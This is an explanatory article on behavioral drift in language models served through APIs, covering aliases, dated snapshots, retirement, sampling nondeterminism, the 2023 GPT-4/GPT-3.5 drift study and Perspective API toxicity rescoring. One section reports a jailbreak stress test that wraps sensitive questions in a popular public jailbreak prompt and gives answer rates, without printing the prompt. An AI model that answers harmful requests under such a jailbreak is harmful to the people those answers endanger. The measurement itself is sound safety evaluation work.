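# Silent updates and behavioral drift in language models served through an API

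## What can change behind a fixed model name

A large language model is a program that continues text, using billions of numbers, called *weights*, that its developer sets during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. An *endpoint* is the combination of address and model name that the program uses for its requests.

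The customer sees only the model's name and its answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) name three groups who rely on a name meaning the same thing from month to month. Developers don't want their products to break, researchers want others to be able to repeat their experiments, and regulators test a system once and then assume that the company keeps serving it. If the answers to the same prompts shift over time by more than chance explains, the endpoint shows *behavioral drift*. Many things can cause drift, and most of them don't change the model's name.

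### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a researcher's script sends a question about picking locks to a model under the name "example-latest". The provider's servers first look up which model the name refers to. This name is an *alias*, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. If the provider did so last night, a different model answers this morning, even though the script hasn't changed.

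Some services run a *router*, a program that decides which model or group of machines handles each request. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a provider might switch to lighter models when traffic peaks, or serve different variants depending on the query. They present these as possibilities, not as observed practices.

The provider or the developer may put a *system prompt* before the user's question, giving the model standing instructions about tone, format or forbidden topics. Editing a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't require training the model. OpenAI announced such an edit to GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, in its *model release notes* for January 22, 2026, to make the model more conversational.

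An input filter, usually a small classifier, may also check the question and can block the request, so the large model never runs. A second filter can check the finished answer before it is returned. A block by a filter and a refusal by the model may be hard to distinguish in the researcher's script, and both raise the *refusal rate*, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer.

The weights can also change. A provider can train a model a little further, for instance after users discover a new *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to decline. The system that runs the weights can change too. Engineers replace graphics processors, rewrite the software that does the arithmetic, or *quantize* the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save money, with some loss of fidelity. Everything between the weights and the user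 (hardware, software, numerical precision, routing and filters) is called the *serving stack*.

A researcher who sees only answers will have trouble telling these layers apart. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to, arguing that any systematic difference can spoil a repeated experiment, whatever its source. This approach is reasonable for checking whether an endpoint still behaves as it did, but it isn't enough to support claims about how a company trained its model, since a new filter would also change the results.

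### Aliases and dated snapshots

The usual protection is to request a *dated snapshot*, a model name with a date or version number that the provider presents as fixed (for example, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`). The three companies mean different things by "fixed", so each one's wording is worth checking.

OpenAI makes the broadest promise, describing snapshots in *chat latest* as a way to lock in a version so that performance and behavior stay consistent. But the model name documented there, `chat-latest`, has no such protection. It points to the Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses, and the snapshot behind it "will be regularly updated". The only snapshot listed is `chat-latest` itself, so researchers can use this name to study the model ChatGPT's users are getting, but they can't keep it from changing. *Feature Request*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, asked for a dated version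 of an earlier alias, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. The user was happy for any hidden system prompt to stay secret, provided that the behavior "won't change out from under published results".

Users can no longer tell from the name alone whether one of OpenAI's newest models is a fixed version. OpenAI's list of accepted API model names includes both `gpt-5.5` and the dated `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, but it has `gpt-5.6-sol`, `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-astra` without dated counterparts.

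Anthropic no longer puts dates in the names of new models, but it still promises that each name refers to a fixed model. Its older models had a dated name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and a shorter alias, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company moved aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of a release. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, models have had only a short name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes as a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls the belief that these newer names are still pointers a common misconception, and it is an understandable one because they look like the old aliases.

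Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of a model under an existing name. The promise doesn't cover the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which can change. Anthropic expects these changes to cause only minor differences, and tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a model starts behaving differently under the same name. This exception matters little for most uses, but it matters a lot for a study of refusals, because safety classifiers can determine whether a harmful request gets an answer.

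Google's wording is the loosest. It sorts its Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental, and says the stable models "usually don't change". A "latest" name is an alias that Google points to each new release of that kind of model, after two weeks' notice by email. According to its release notes, Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` twice within four months, to `gemini-3-flash-preview` on January 21, 2026, and to `gemini-3.5-flash` on May 19.

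Even a fixed snapshot is eventually retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* commits the company to at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants such as the chat aliases, and as little as two weeks for previews, with an exception where safety or compliance requires faster action. Both GPT-4 versions compared in a much-cited 2023 study are past the shutdown dates OpenAI set. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. Anthropic told customers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30. An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, had promised at least six months, subject to a footnote. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes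 to make old models available again at some point, but that doesn't help researchers who need to run a comparison this year.

In its guide to model names, Google promises two weeks' notice for preview models but sets no minimum for stable ones. In practice, the notice can be short. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on October 13, 2026. On December 1, Google announced that it would send all requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, according to Releasebot's copy of Google's announcements, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

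How a provider handles requests for a retired model matters more than how much notice it gives. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail with an error. The same thing typically happens on Google's cloud platform, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. On the Gemini API, though, Google has begun to redirect old names. Since October 8, 2026, requests for `gemini-3.5-flash`, which Google's documentation had used as an example of a stable model name, have gone to `gemini-3.6-flash`. Unlike an error, which would stop a researcher's script and reveal the change, a redirect lets the script finish and produce results for the wrong model.

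### Why an unchanged model gives varying answers

Even if the weights, prompt and machines stay the same, the researcher may get two different answers when sending the lock-picking question twice.

Most of this variation is deliberate. A model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of drawing token $i$ is

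$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This is the *softmax* formula. Suppose the first token of the answer can only be "Sorry", with a logit of 2, or "Sure", with a logit of 1. At $T = 1$ the model starts with "Sorry" 73 percent of the time. At $T = 0.5$ that rises to 88 percent, and at $T = 0.1$ to more than 99.99 percent. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, where the convention is to take the token with the highest logit. So if the first word decides whether the model helps, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 is enough to raise the refusal rate for this prompt from 73 to 100 percent.

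Researchers have often set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness, but that option is disappearing. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the API version dated October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. On earlier API versions, Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward already reject any value but the default. A published measurement made at temperature 0 can't be repeated as written on these models.

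Temperature 0 doesn't remove all variation, because the model's scores for possible tokens also vary. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the *log probabilities* of the first token of the answer, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities at $T = 1$. Random sampling doesn't affect these values, but they still fluctuated around an average.

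The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the contents of the batch can affect how the software splits up and orders its sums. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the problem to this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Chauvin and colleagues explain that most of the software gives identical results for an identical batch, but the result for a single request can depend on the other requests in its batch. To imitate this on their own machines, they shuffled 16 test prompts in with 48 random ones. Successive requests to a commercial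 service are also likely to run on different processors, which adds noise.

The differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token then builds on different text.

### Randomness, updates and retirement

Randomness can change individual answers but has little effect on averages over many prompts. Suppose a team sends 500 harmful requests to Model A in March, and the model declines 430 of them, a refusal rate of 86 percent. Suppose also that it always declines 400 of the prompts, never declines 40, and declines each of the other 60 half the time. If the team repeated the test the same afternoon, the count would fall between about 422 and 438 in 95 runs out of 100. Randomness could therefore explain a drop to 425, but not a drop to 330.

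An update changes the probabilities of a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues use a strict definition from earlier research, under which two endpoints are equivalent only if they give the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt. No one can test every prompt, so the statistical methods for detecting updates all work from samples.

A *silent update* is a change of any size to what an endpoint serves that the provider doesn't tell users about when it happens. The provider may explain it weeks later, after complaints, or never. People often use the phrase for any change that surprised them, including ones the provider had announced somewhere they didn't read. An announced update can also leave the model's name unchanged. On May 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the API, and kept the name. A team whose experiment straddled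 that date would have mixed two versions in one dataset, but it could learn this from the release notes and split the data.

Retirement removes a model instead of altering it, but the provider may redirect the retired name to another model. A user who missed the notice will experience this as a silent update, though the provider regards it as an announced retirement.

### Values, findings and conclusions

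A team that repeats an old measurement with the same prompts and procedure can get the same result in more than one sense. *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing* (Cohen et al., 2018) distinguishes three things that a repetition may or may not reproduce. A *value* is a number that the original study reported. A *finding* is a relationship between values, such as one system scoring higher than another. A *conclusion* is the broader claim that the researchers drew from their findings.

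Suppose the invented study also tested a second model. In March, Model A declined 86 percent of the 500 requests and Model B declined 70 percent. From these values, the team found that A refuses more often than B. They knew that the two developers had used different training methods, and concluded that A's method is better at teaching a model to refuse.

In September another team reruns the test and gets 82 percent for A and 68 percent for B. The finding that A scores higher than B still holds, but A's original value does not, because 20 fewer refusals is a bigger change than the 60 wavering prompts would plausibly produce. If the second team had got 66 percent for A and 70 percent for B, it would have reproduced B's value exactly, but the finding would no longer hold.

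The conclusion can turn out to be unsupported even if a rerun reproduces every number. Suppose the rerun returns 86 and 70 percent again, and A's provider then discloses that an input filter had always blocked a third of the requests before they reached the model. The values and the finding are still correct, but they were never good evidence about training. Conversely, once A's provider retires the model, nobody can check the 86 percent or the comparison with B, but anyone who can train two new models by the two methods can still test the conclusion.

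A failed rerun therefore doesn't show that the first team made a mistake. The 86 percent may have been accurate in March for the system then served under that name.

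## Comparing dated versions: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In the spring of 2023, many ChatGPT users came to believe that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had got worse since its release in March. Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied this on July 13. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he hypothesized that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. Later that month, Chen, Zaharia and Zou, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). It compared March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and found large differences in both models. The researchers revised the paper substantially after criticism, and the numbers below come from the revised version unless otherwise noted.

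### Eight tasks and three measures

OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side. The GPT-4 versions had the dated names `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`. The team sent each prompt as a user message, kept the default system prompt, and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

Each of the eight tasks had its own main score, such as the share of correct answers. The team also recorded the length of each response in characters and the *answer mismatch*, the share of prompts on which the two versions gave different final answers. Responses with the same final answer count as a match even if their wording and reasoning differ.

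| Task (number of prompts) | Score, in percent | GPT-4 March | GPT-4 June | GPT-3.5 March | GPT-3.5 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (1,000) | Correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Answered | 97.6 | 22.1 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
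| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches (7,405) | Exact match | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| Writing code (50) | Passes tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam (340) | Correct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

Mismatch is worth recording because accuracy alone can hide changes in a model's answers. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy barely moved, from 54.3 to 54.7 percent, yet 27.9 percent of its answers changed. The June version fixed some old mistakes and made about as many new ones.

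Chen and colleagues chose the tasks partly because they are easy to score, and say they aimed to show that large drift exists on simple tasks, not to assess the models as a whole. The table therefore doesn't measure how much drift a typical user experienced.

### Sensitive questions and a jailbreak

For the safety test, the team wrote 100 questions that a model should decline to answer directly, such as a request for ways to make money by breaking the law, and labelled all the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in its March version and 5 in its June version. For GPT-3.5, the number rose from 2 to 8.

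With only 100 questions, chance could produce some of this. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prompts, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For GPT-4 this gives a drop of 16 points, plus or minus 9. Performance on questions of this sort clearly fell, though the true drop could be anywhere from 7 to 25 points. GPT-3.5's rise is 6 points, plus or minus 6, so there may have been no true rise.

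The mismatch figures, 16 percent for GPT-4 and 6 percent for GPT-3.5, equal the net changes. GPT-4 therefore stopped answering 16 questions and didn't start answering any, while GPT-3.5 started answering 6 and didn't stop answering any. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all 16 would have gone in the same direction about once in 33,000 tries. For 6 changes, the figure is once in 32, which is suggestive but weak evidence.

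The update also changed how the two models compared. In March, GPT-4 answered 21 questions and GPT-3.5 answered only 2. In June, GPT-4 answered 5 and GPT-3.5 answered 8, a difference too small to be meaningful. A paper reporting that GPT-4 refuses less often than GPT-3.5 would have been correct about the March versions, but the June results would not have supported it.

Chen and colleagues then put the same questions inside a jailbreak prompt, the one with the most user votes on a large website that collected them. GPT-4 answered 78 of the 100 questions in March and 31 in June, a drop of 47 points, plus or minus 12, which is too large to be noise. GPT-3.5 answered all 100 in March and 96 in June, a difference that could easily be noise.

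The team concludes that the update made GPT-4 more robust to jailbreaking, but tested only one jailbreak prompt. That prompt was already popular and public, so OpenAI could have trained the June version to resist it without improving its resistance to others. Even so, the June version was about six times as likely to answer a sensitive question with the jailbreak as without it.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI probably added a "stronger safety layer" to GPT-4 in June. It isn't clear from the responses whether this was further training, a filter or something else, but the refusals themselves changed. The average length of GPT-4's responses to the plain questions fell from 652 characters to 141, partly because the March version often gave a paragraph of reasons for declining and the June version tended to give a one-line apology. A program that counts refusals by searching for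 stock phrases could mistake a rewording like this for a change in how often the model refuses, a problem the hand labels avoid.

### Survey answers and a check for noise

Willingness to answer changed most on harmless opinion questions. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested both models on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, and GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6 percent in March to 22.1 percent in June. When asked whether the United States would be more or less important in the world in 30 years, the March version chose "less important", while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions.

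Some people would count that as an improvement. But the update removed more than three-quarters of the data for a researcher studying the political opinions GPT-4 expresses, and there is no reason to think the remaining answers were representative of the missing ones.

The June version of GPT-3.5 still answered nearly every question, but about 27 percent of its answers differed from the March version's. For this task, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to estimate how much of the change could be noise. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8 percent of the questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, so noise could explain at most about a quarter of the mismatch between versions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls these two figures the closest published counterpart of a *null test*, which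 compares two samples from the same unchanged model.

Self-disagreement was more than twice as high in June as in March, at the same temperature and on the same questions. A noise level measured on one version may not hold for the next, and applying it to a different task is riskier still. GPT-3.5 changed its response to 6 percent of the sensitive questions, less than its 7.0 percent self-disagreement on the survey. Without repeat runs on the sensitive questions, this comparison is only a reason for caution, but it is another reason not to make much of GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8.

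### The prime-number dispute

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent of the time in June. The result reached the newspapers, with some headlines saying that ChatGPT was getting stupider, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

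All 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that the test couldn't distinguish a model that checks for primes from one that says "prime" to everything. They asked the same four versions about 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. On this evidence, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and the updates had changed only each model's default guess.

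Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's *capabilities*, which are what it can do under some prompt, and its *behavior*, which is what it actually does with the prompt it gets. They explain that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which a company never repeats for the same model. Companies regularly adjust the model's behavior through *fine-tuning*, a cheaper later stage that can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a model's behavior to vary a good deal over time while its capabilities stay largely the same, and they saw nothing in the paper that contradicted this.

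Chen and colleagues responded by adding 500 composites of their own to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The breakdown of its answers, as percentages of all 1,000 numbers, shows what happened:

| Version and true answer | Model answered "composite" | Model answered "prime" | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, composite numbers | 35.2 | 14.7 | 0.1 |
| March, prime numbers | 0.9 | 48.8 | 0.3 |
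| June, composite numbers | 49.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| June, prime numbers | 48.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The critics were right about the June version, which called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite (49.9 + 48.8; the paper gives the sum as 99.7, an addition error). It scored 51.1 percent, and a program that always answered "composite" would score 50 percent.

The March version got 35.2 out of 50 composites right, or 70.4 percent. If it had guessed "prime" every time, it would have got almost none of them right. Its score therefore looks like evidence of a real ability, which the June version had lost or no longer used.

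But the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed with shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Of these 16,907 numbers, 11,401 (about 67 percent) end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would correctly classify about 67 percent of the composites and all of the primes, for an overall score of 83.7 percent, almost exactly the March version's 84.0.

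This match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the last digit, but other details also suggest it did. Adding a check for divisibility by 3 would catch about 82 percent of the composites, well above the March version's rate. One of that version's responses, quoted by Chen and colleagues, includes the false claim that 4323 isn't divisible by 3 (it is 3 × 1441). The reasons it gave for calling 16450 and 9175 composite were that the first is even and the second is divisible by 5. For primes, it usually listed the possible divisors and concluded that none worked, without doing any of the divisions. Chen and colleagues read eight responses closely and judge the logic "mostly sound", but Narayanan and Kapoor say the model only pretended to run the procedure.

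The revision answers the objection that the original test contained only primes. It shows that GPT-4's March answers carried some information about the numbers and its June answers almost none. But most of the new composites were easy, so the March version still may not have been really testing for primes.

The June version clearly stopped writing out its steps. Every prompt included a request to think step by step, a technique known as *chain-of-thought* prompting, but the average response shrank from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". The request raised the March version's score by 24.4 points, from 59.6 percent, and the June version's by only 0.1. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version skipped the steps, but thought this was irrelevant because the steps didn't contain a real test in March either.

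Chen and colleagues got better evidence from a second mathematical task, added after the first version of the paper. A number is *happy* if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The team asked the models how many happy numbers there are in a short interval, such as 3904 to 3912. The correct answer ranged from 0 to 4, so a model that always gave the same answer could not score much more than a third. GPT-4 scored 83.6 percent in March, which it can't have done by guessing. In June it answered "1" about three-quarters of the time and scored 35.2 percent.

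When the team removed the request to think step by step, the March version scored 27.0 percent and the June version 32.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The two versions were about equally poor at answering directly, and all of the March version's advantage came from writing out the working. This supports the critics' general view better than their own test did, because the June version may well have still been able to do the working with a suitable prompt. That doesn't much help anyone whose prompt had stopped working, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that a change of behavior can affect users much as a loss of capability would.

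Neither side thought the study showed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse on purpose. Zaharia confirmed to the critics that the team wasn't suggesting this, and Zou told Scientific American that it is "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse. Kapoor speculated in the same article that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 on fewer primes and more composites after March, which would have accidentally changed its default answer. OpenAI declined to comment on the paper, so his explanation is unconfirmed.

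### Code that works but doesn't run

The team tested coding on the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They told the models to return only code and submitted each response to the site's automatic checker without editing it. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52 to 10 percent, a result that depended on leaving the responses unedited.

The June version had begun to put three backquotes before and after its code, formatting that makes code display neatly in a chat window. The checker can't read the backquotes as Python, so it rejects the whole response. For the first version of the paper, the team hadn't tested whether the code inside the backquotes was correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the newer model had been penalized for output meant to be more helpful. The revised paper includes that test. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's pass rate rose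 from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 46 to 48 percent.

The same responses therefore support claims both that GPT-4 got much worse at coding and that it got better. The fall of 42 points, plus or minus 16, is statistically clear with 50 problems, but it reflects a change in formatting. The code itself improved by 18 points, plus or minus 19, so the improvement may not be real, and the data support only the conclusion that the June version's code was probably no worse. The formatting change still mattered to anyone whose software ran GPT-4's output directly, because that output would have failed nine times out of ten after the switch.

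Better formatting could also raise a score. One task used LangChain, a software package that lets a model search Wikipedia in several steps and requires each reply to follow a set format. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 percent in March to 37.8 percent in June. In Chen and colleagues' example, the March version had found the right answer, that two politicians were both Democrats, but didn't put it in the required format, so the software returned an error. The March score is a poor measure of what GPT-4 could find on Wikipedia at the time.

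Chen and colleagues suspect that many of these shifts occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this separately with simple commands. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The June version did use the brackets, but it wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter, which the team scored as a failure. Strict scoring is a less plausible explanation for another result. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", GPT-4 complied 74 percent of the time in March and 19 percent in June.

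### Announced versions and the name that pointed to them

Chen and colleagues introduce their study by saying that it is opaque when and how OpenAI updates its models. How OpenAI made this update was certainly opaque, but the update wasn't silent, because OpenAI announced the date in advance. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published on June 13, the company told developers that the aliases `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` would switch to the June versions on June 27. Developers could stay on a March version by using its dated name.

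A team that sent the study's 100 sensitive questions to the `gpt-4` alias in early June and again in July would have seen the refusal rate rise from about 79 to about 95 percent without changing its own code. The rate should not have changed for a team using `gpt-4-0314`.

This design can't show whether a dated version's behavior stayed the same over time. OpenAI stated on July 20, in an update to the same post, that each dated version was stable and that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Testing that promise would require querying one dated name at two different times. Chen and colleagues compared two different names, so their results are consistent with OpenAI having kept its promise. OpenAI also conceded in the update that there might be "some tasks where the performance gets worse", and gave this as the reason for letting customers choose a fixed version.

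Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University in Beijing tracked the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` from March 2023 onward in *ChatLog*, using the default temperature of 1. Once a month they ran 20 standard language tests, with 38,730 questions in all. Every day they also asked the same 1,000 questions three times each and averaged the results. These questions came from a Reddit forum where people request simple explanations.

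The monthly scores changed much less than the headline numbers for GPT-4. Seven months of results on 20 tests give 120 month-to-month changes, and only two exceed 5 points. The score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 58.1 to 48.2 between March and April, and the score on spotting spam messages fell from 82.4 to 74.8 between June and July. The score on grade-school mathematics stayed near 78 percent until June and then dropped to 73.4.

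These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues. *ChatLog* covers only GPT-3.5, whose scores on the medical exam and visual puzzles also changed little between versions in their study. The largest changes they found came mostly from GPT-4, on tasks where a refusal, a missing chain of thought or a formatting mark could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Small changes in average scores can also hide many changes in individual answers, as the medical exam showed, and the monthly scores in *ChatLog* don't measure how many answers changed.

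The daily test is the more informative half of *ChatLog* because it shows when a change happened. Tu and colleagues measured what share of the words in each answer also appeared in a human-written answer to the same question. The average was 0.282 until March 23, 0.297 from March 24 to June 27, and 0.246 from June 28, the day after OpenAI's announced switch. The team split each of the two later periods in half and found no significant difference between the halves, so the shifts in March and June probably reflect real changes rather than a noisy measure.

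The June step confirms that daily questions can detect a known update to within a day. The March step is harder to explain. OpenAI's June post called the new versions "the first update to these models", so by the company's account there was no update in March. Tu and colleagues attribute the step to a version change, and the drop on SQuAD happened at around the same time. The cause may have been a silent update to the model or the serving stack, or a change in how the team collected its data, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

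## When the grader changes: the Perspective API and toxicity scores

The GPT-4 comparison and *ChatLog* looked for changes in the models under test. But a test result also depends on whatever scores the answers. Large test sets produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually score them with a *judge*, which is another model or a classifier. If the company that runs the judge updates it, a tested model's score can change even though the model has stayed the same.

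The best-documented case is the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 on each of several attributes, such as insult, threat and toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The score is supposed to be the probability that a text has the attribute, not a measure of how bad the text is. Even that probability is hard to interpret because, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw normalized the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real discussion. Researchers mostly turn the score into a yes or no with a cutoff, often 0.5.

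Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. The API was free, fast and backed by Google. After two popular benchmarks adopted it, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too.

### How researchers score a model's toxicity

One of those benchmarks is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. It contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each cut in two. The tested model gets the first part, the prompt, and continues it, usually 25 times. Each prompt's Perspective score places it in the toxic or the non-toxic group, and the continuations' scores measure how toxic the model's output is.

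Researchers summarize these scores in three ways. Let $s_{ij}$ be the toxicity score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts in all. *Expected maximum toxicity* takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages over the prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij}$$

*Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. *Toxic fraction* is the share of all continuations above 0.5.

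Suppose a model continues two prompts four times each, and the continuations score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.55 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 for the second. Expected maximum toxicity is 0.5, toxicity probability is 50 percent, and toxic fraction is 12.5 percent, or one continuation in eight. If an update to the judge lowers every score by 0.1, expected maximum toxicity falls to 0.4 and the other two measures fall to zero. Measures that use a cutoff can shift sharply after a small change in the judge, or not at all if no score is near the cutoff.

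### The same sentences, scored twice

*Rescoring* means running the judge again on stored text. The tested model doesn't run again, which avoids the problem that made the March step in *ChatLog* so hard to explain. If the researcher sends the same text in the same way, a systematic difference in the scores must come from the judge.

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which its creators had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report the drop in toxic prompts as 49 percent in both the preprint and the EMNLP version, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts in the paper's table imply 46 percent.

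The scores for the full sentences, each made up of a prompt and its original continuation, changed even more. Gehman and colleagues had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale.

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

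The most toxic group lost almost four-fifths of its sentences, but this overstates how much the Perspective API's scores had fallen in general. Most sentences on the web are harmless, so a search of a huge collection for 25,000 sentences with very high scores will also pick up many harmless ones that the API scored too high. A new version that made different mistakes would give those sentences lower scores, even if its scores were the same on average.

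The old scores that fell furthest look like mistakes of this kind. Pozzobon and colleagues list "Are you developing an IoT product", which dropped from 0.78 to 0.02, and the start of a sentence explaining that arthropods are invertebrates, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Several other prompts on the list contain Indian, Indonesian or Russian names. The scores that rose most were mostly for prompts with unusual compound swearwords that the old version had missed. These are extreme cases, but they suggest that Jigsaw had improved Perspective, though an improvement makes old and new scores just as hard to compare as a deterioration would.

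### A leaderboard with scores from different dates

The other benchmark, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), is a public leaderboard that Stanford researchers started in November 2022. In its toxicity test, each model writes five continuations for each of the same 1,000 prompts. HELM's maintainers scored the continuations when they added a model and kept those scores, so different versions of the Perspective API might have scored models added in different months.

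Pozzobon and colleagues downloaded the stored continuations of all 37 models and rescored them in April 2023. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` moved from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, with 21 changes in rank.

The toxic fraction was identical for the other 24 models, and the scores of recently added models didn't change. This informal null test suggests that Perspective gave stable scores to the same text over a short period, so the changes for older models are unlikely to be noise.

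The ranking exaggerates the size of the changes, though. The toxic fraction of `text-curie-001` fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, but the model passed 12 others because so many had nearly the same score. OpenAI's `text-davinci-002` dropped three places while its value stayed at 0.101. Cohere's models did best before and after the rescoring. (Pozzobon and colleagues worked for Cohere or its research arm.) Both sets of scores placed much the same models among the least toxic, but the order in the lower half depended on when each model was added.

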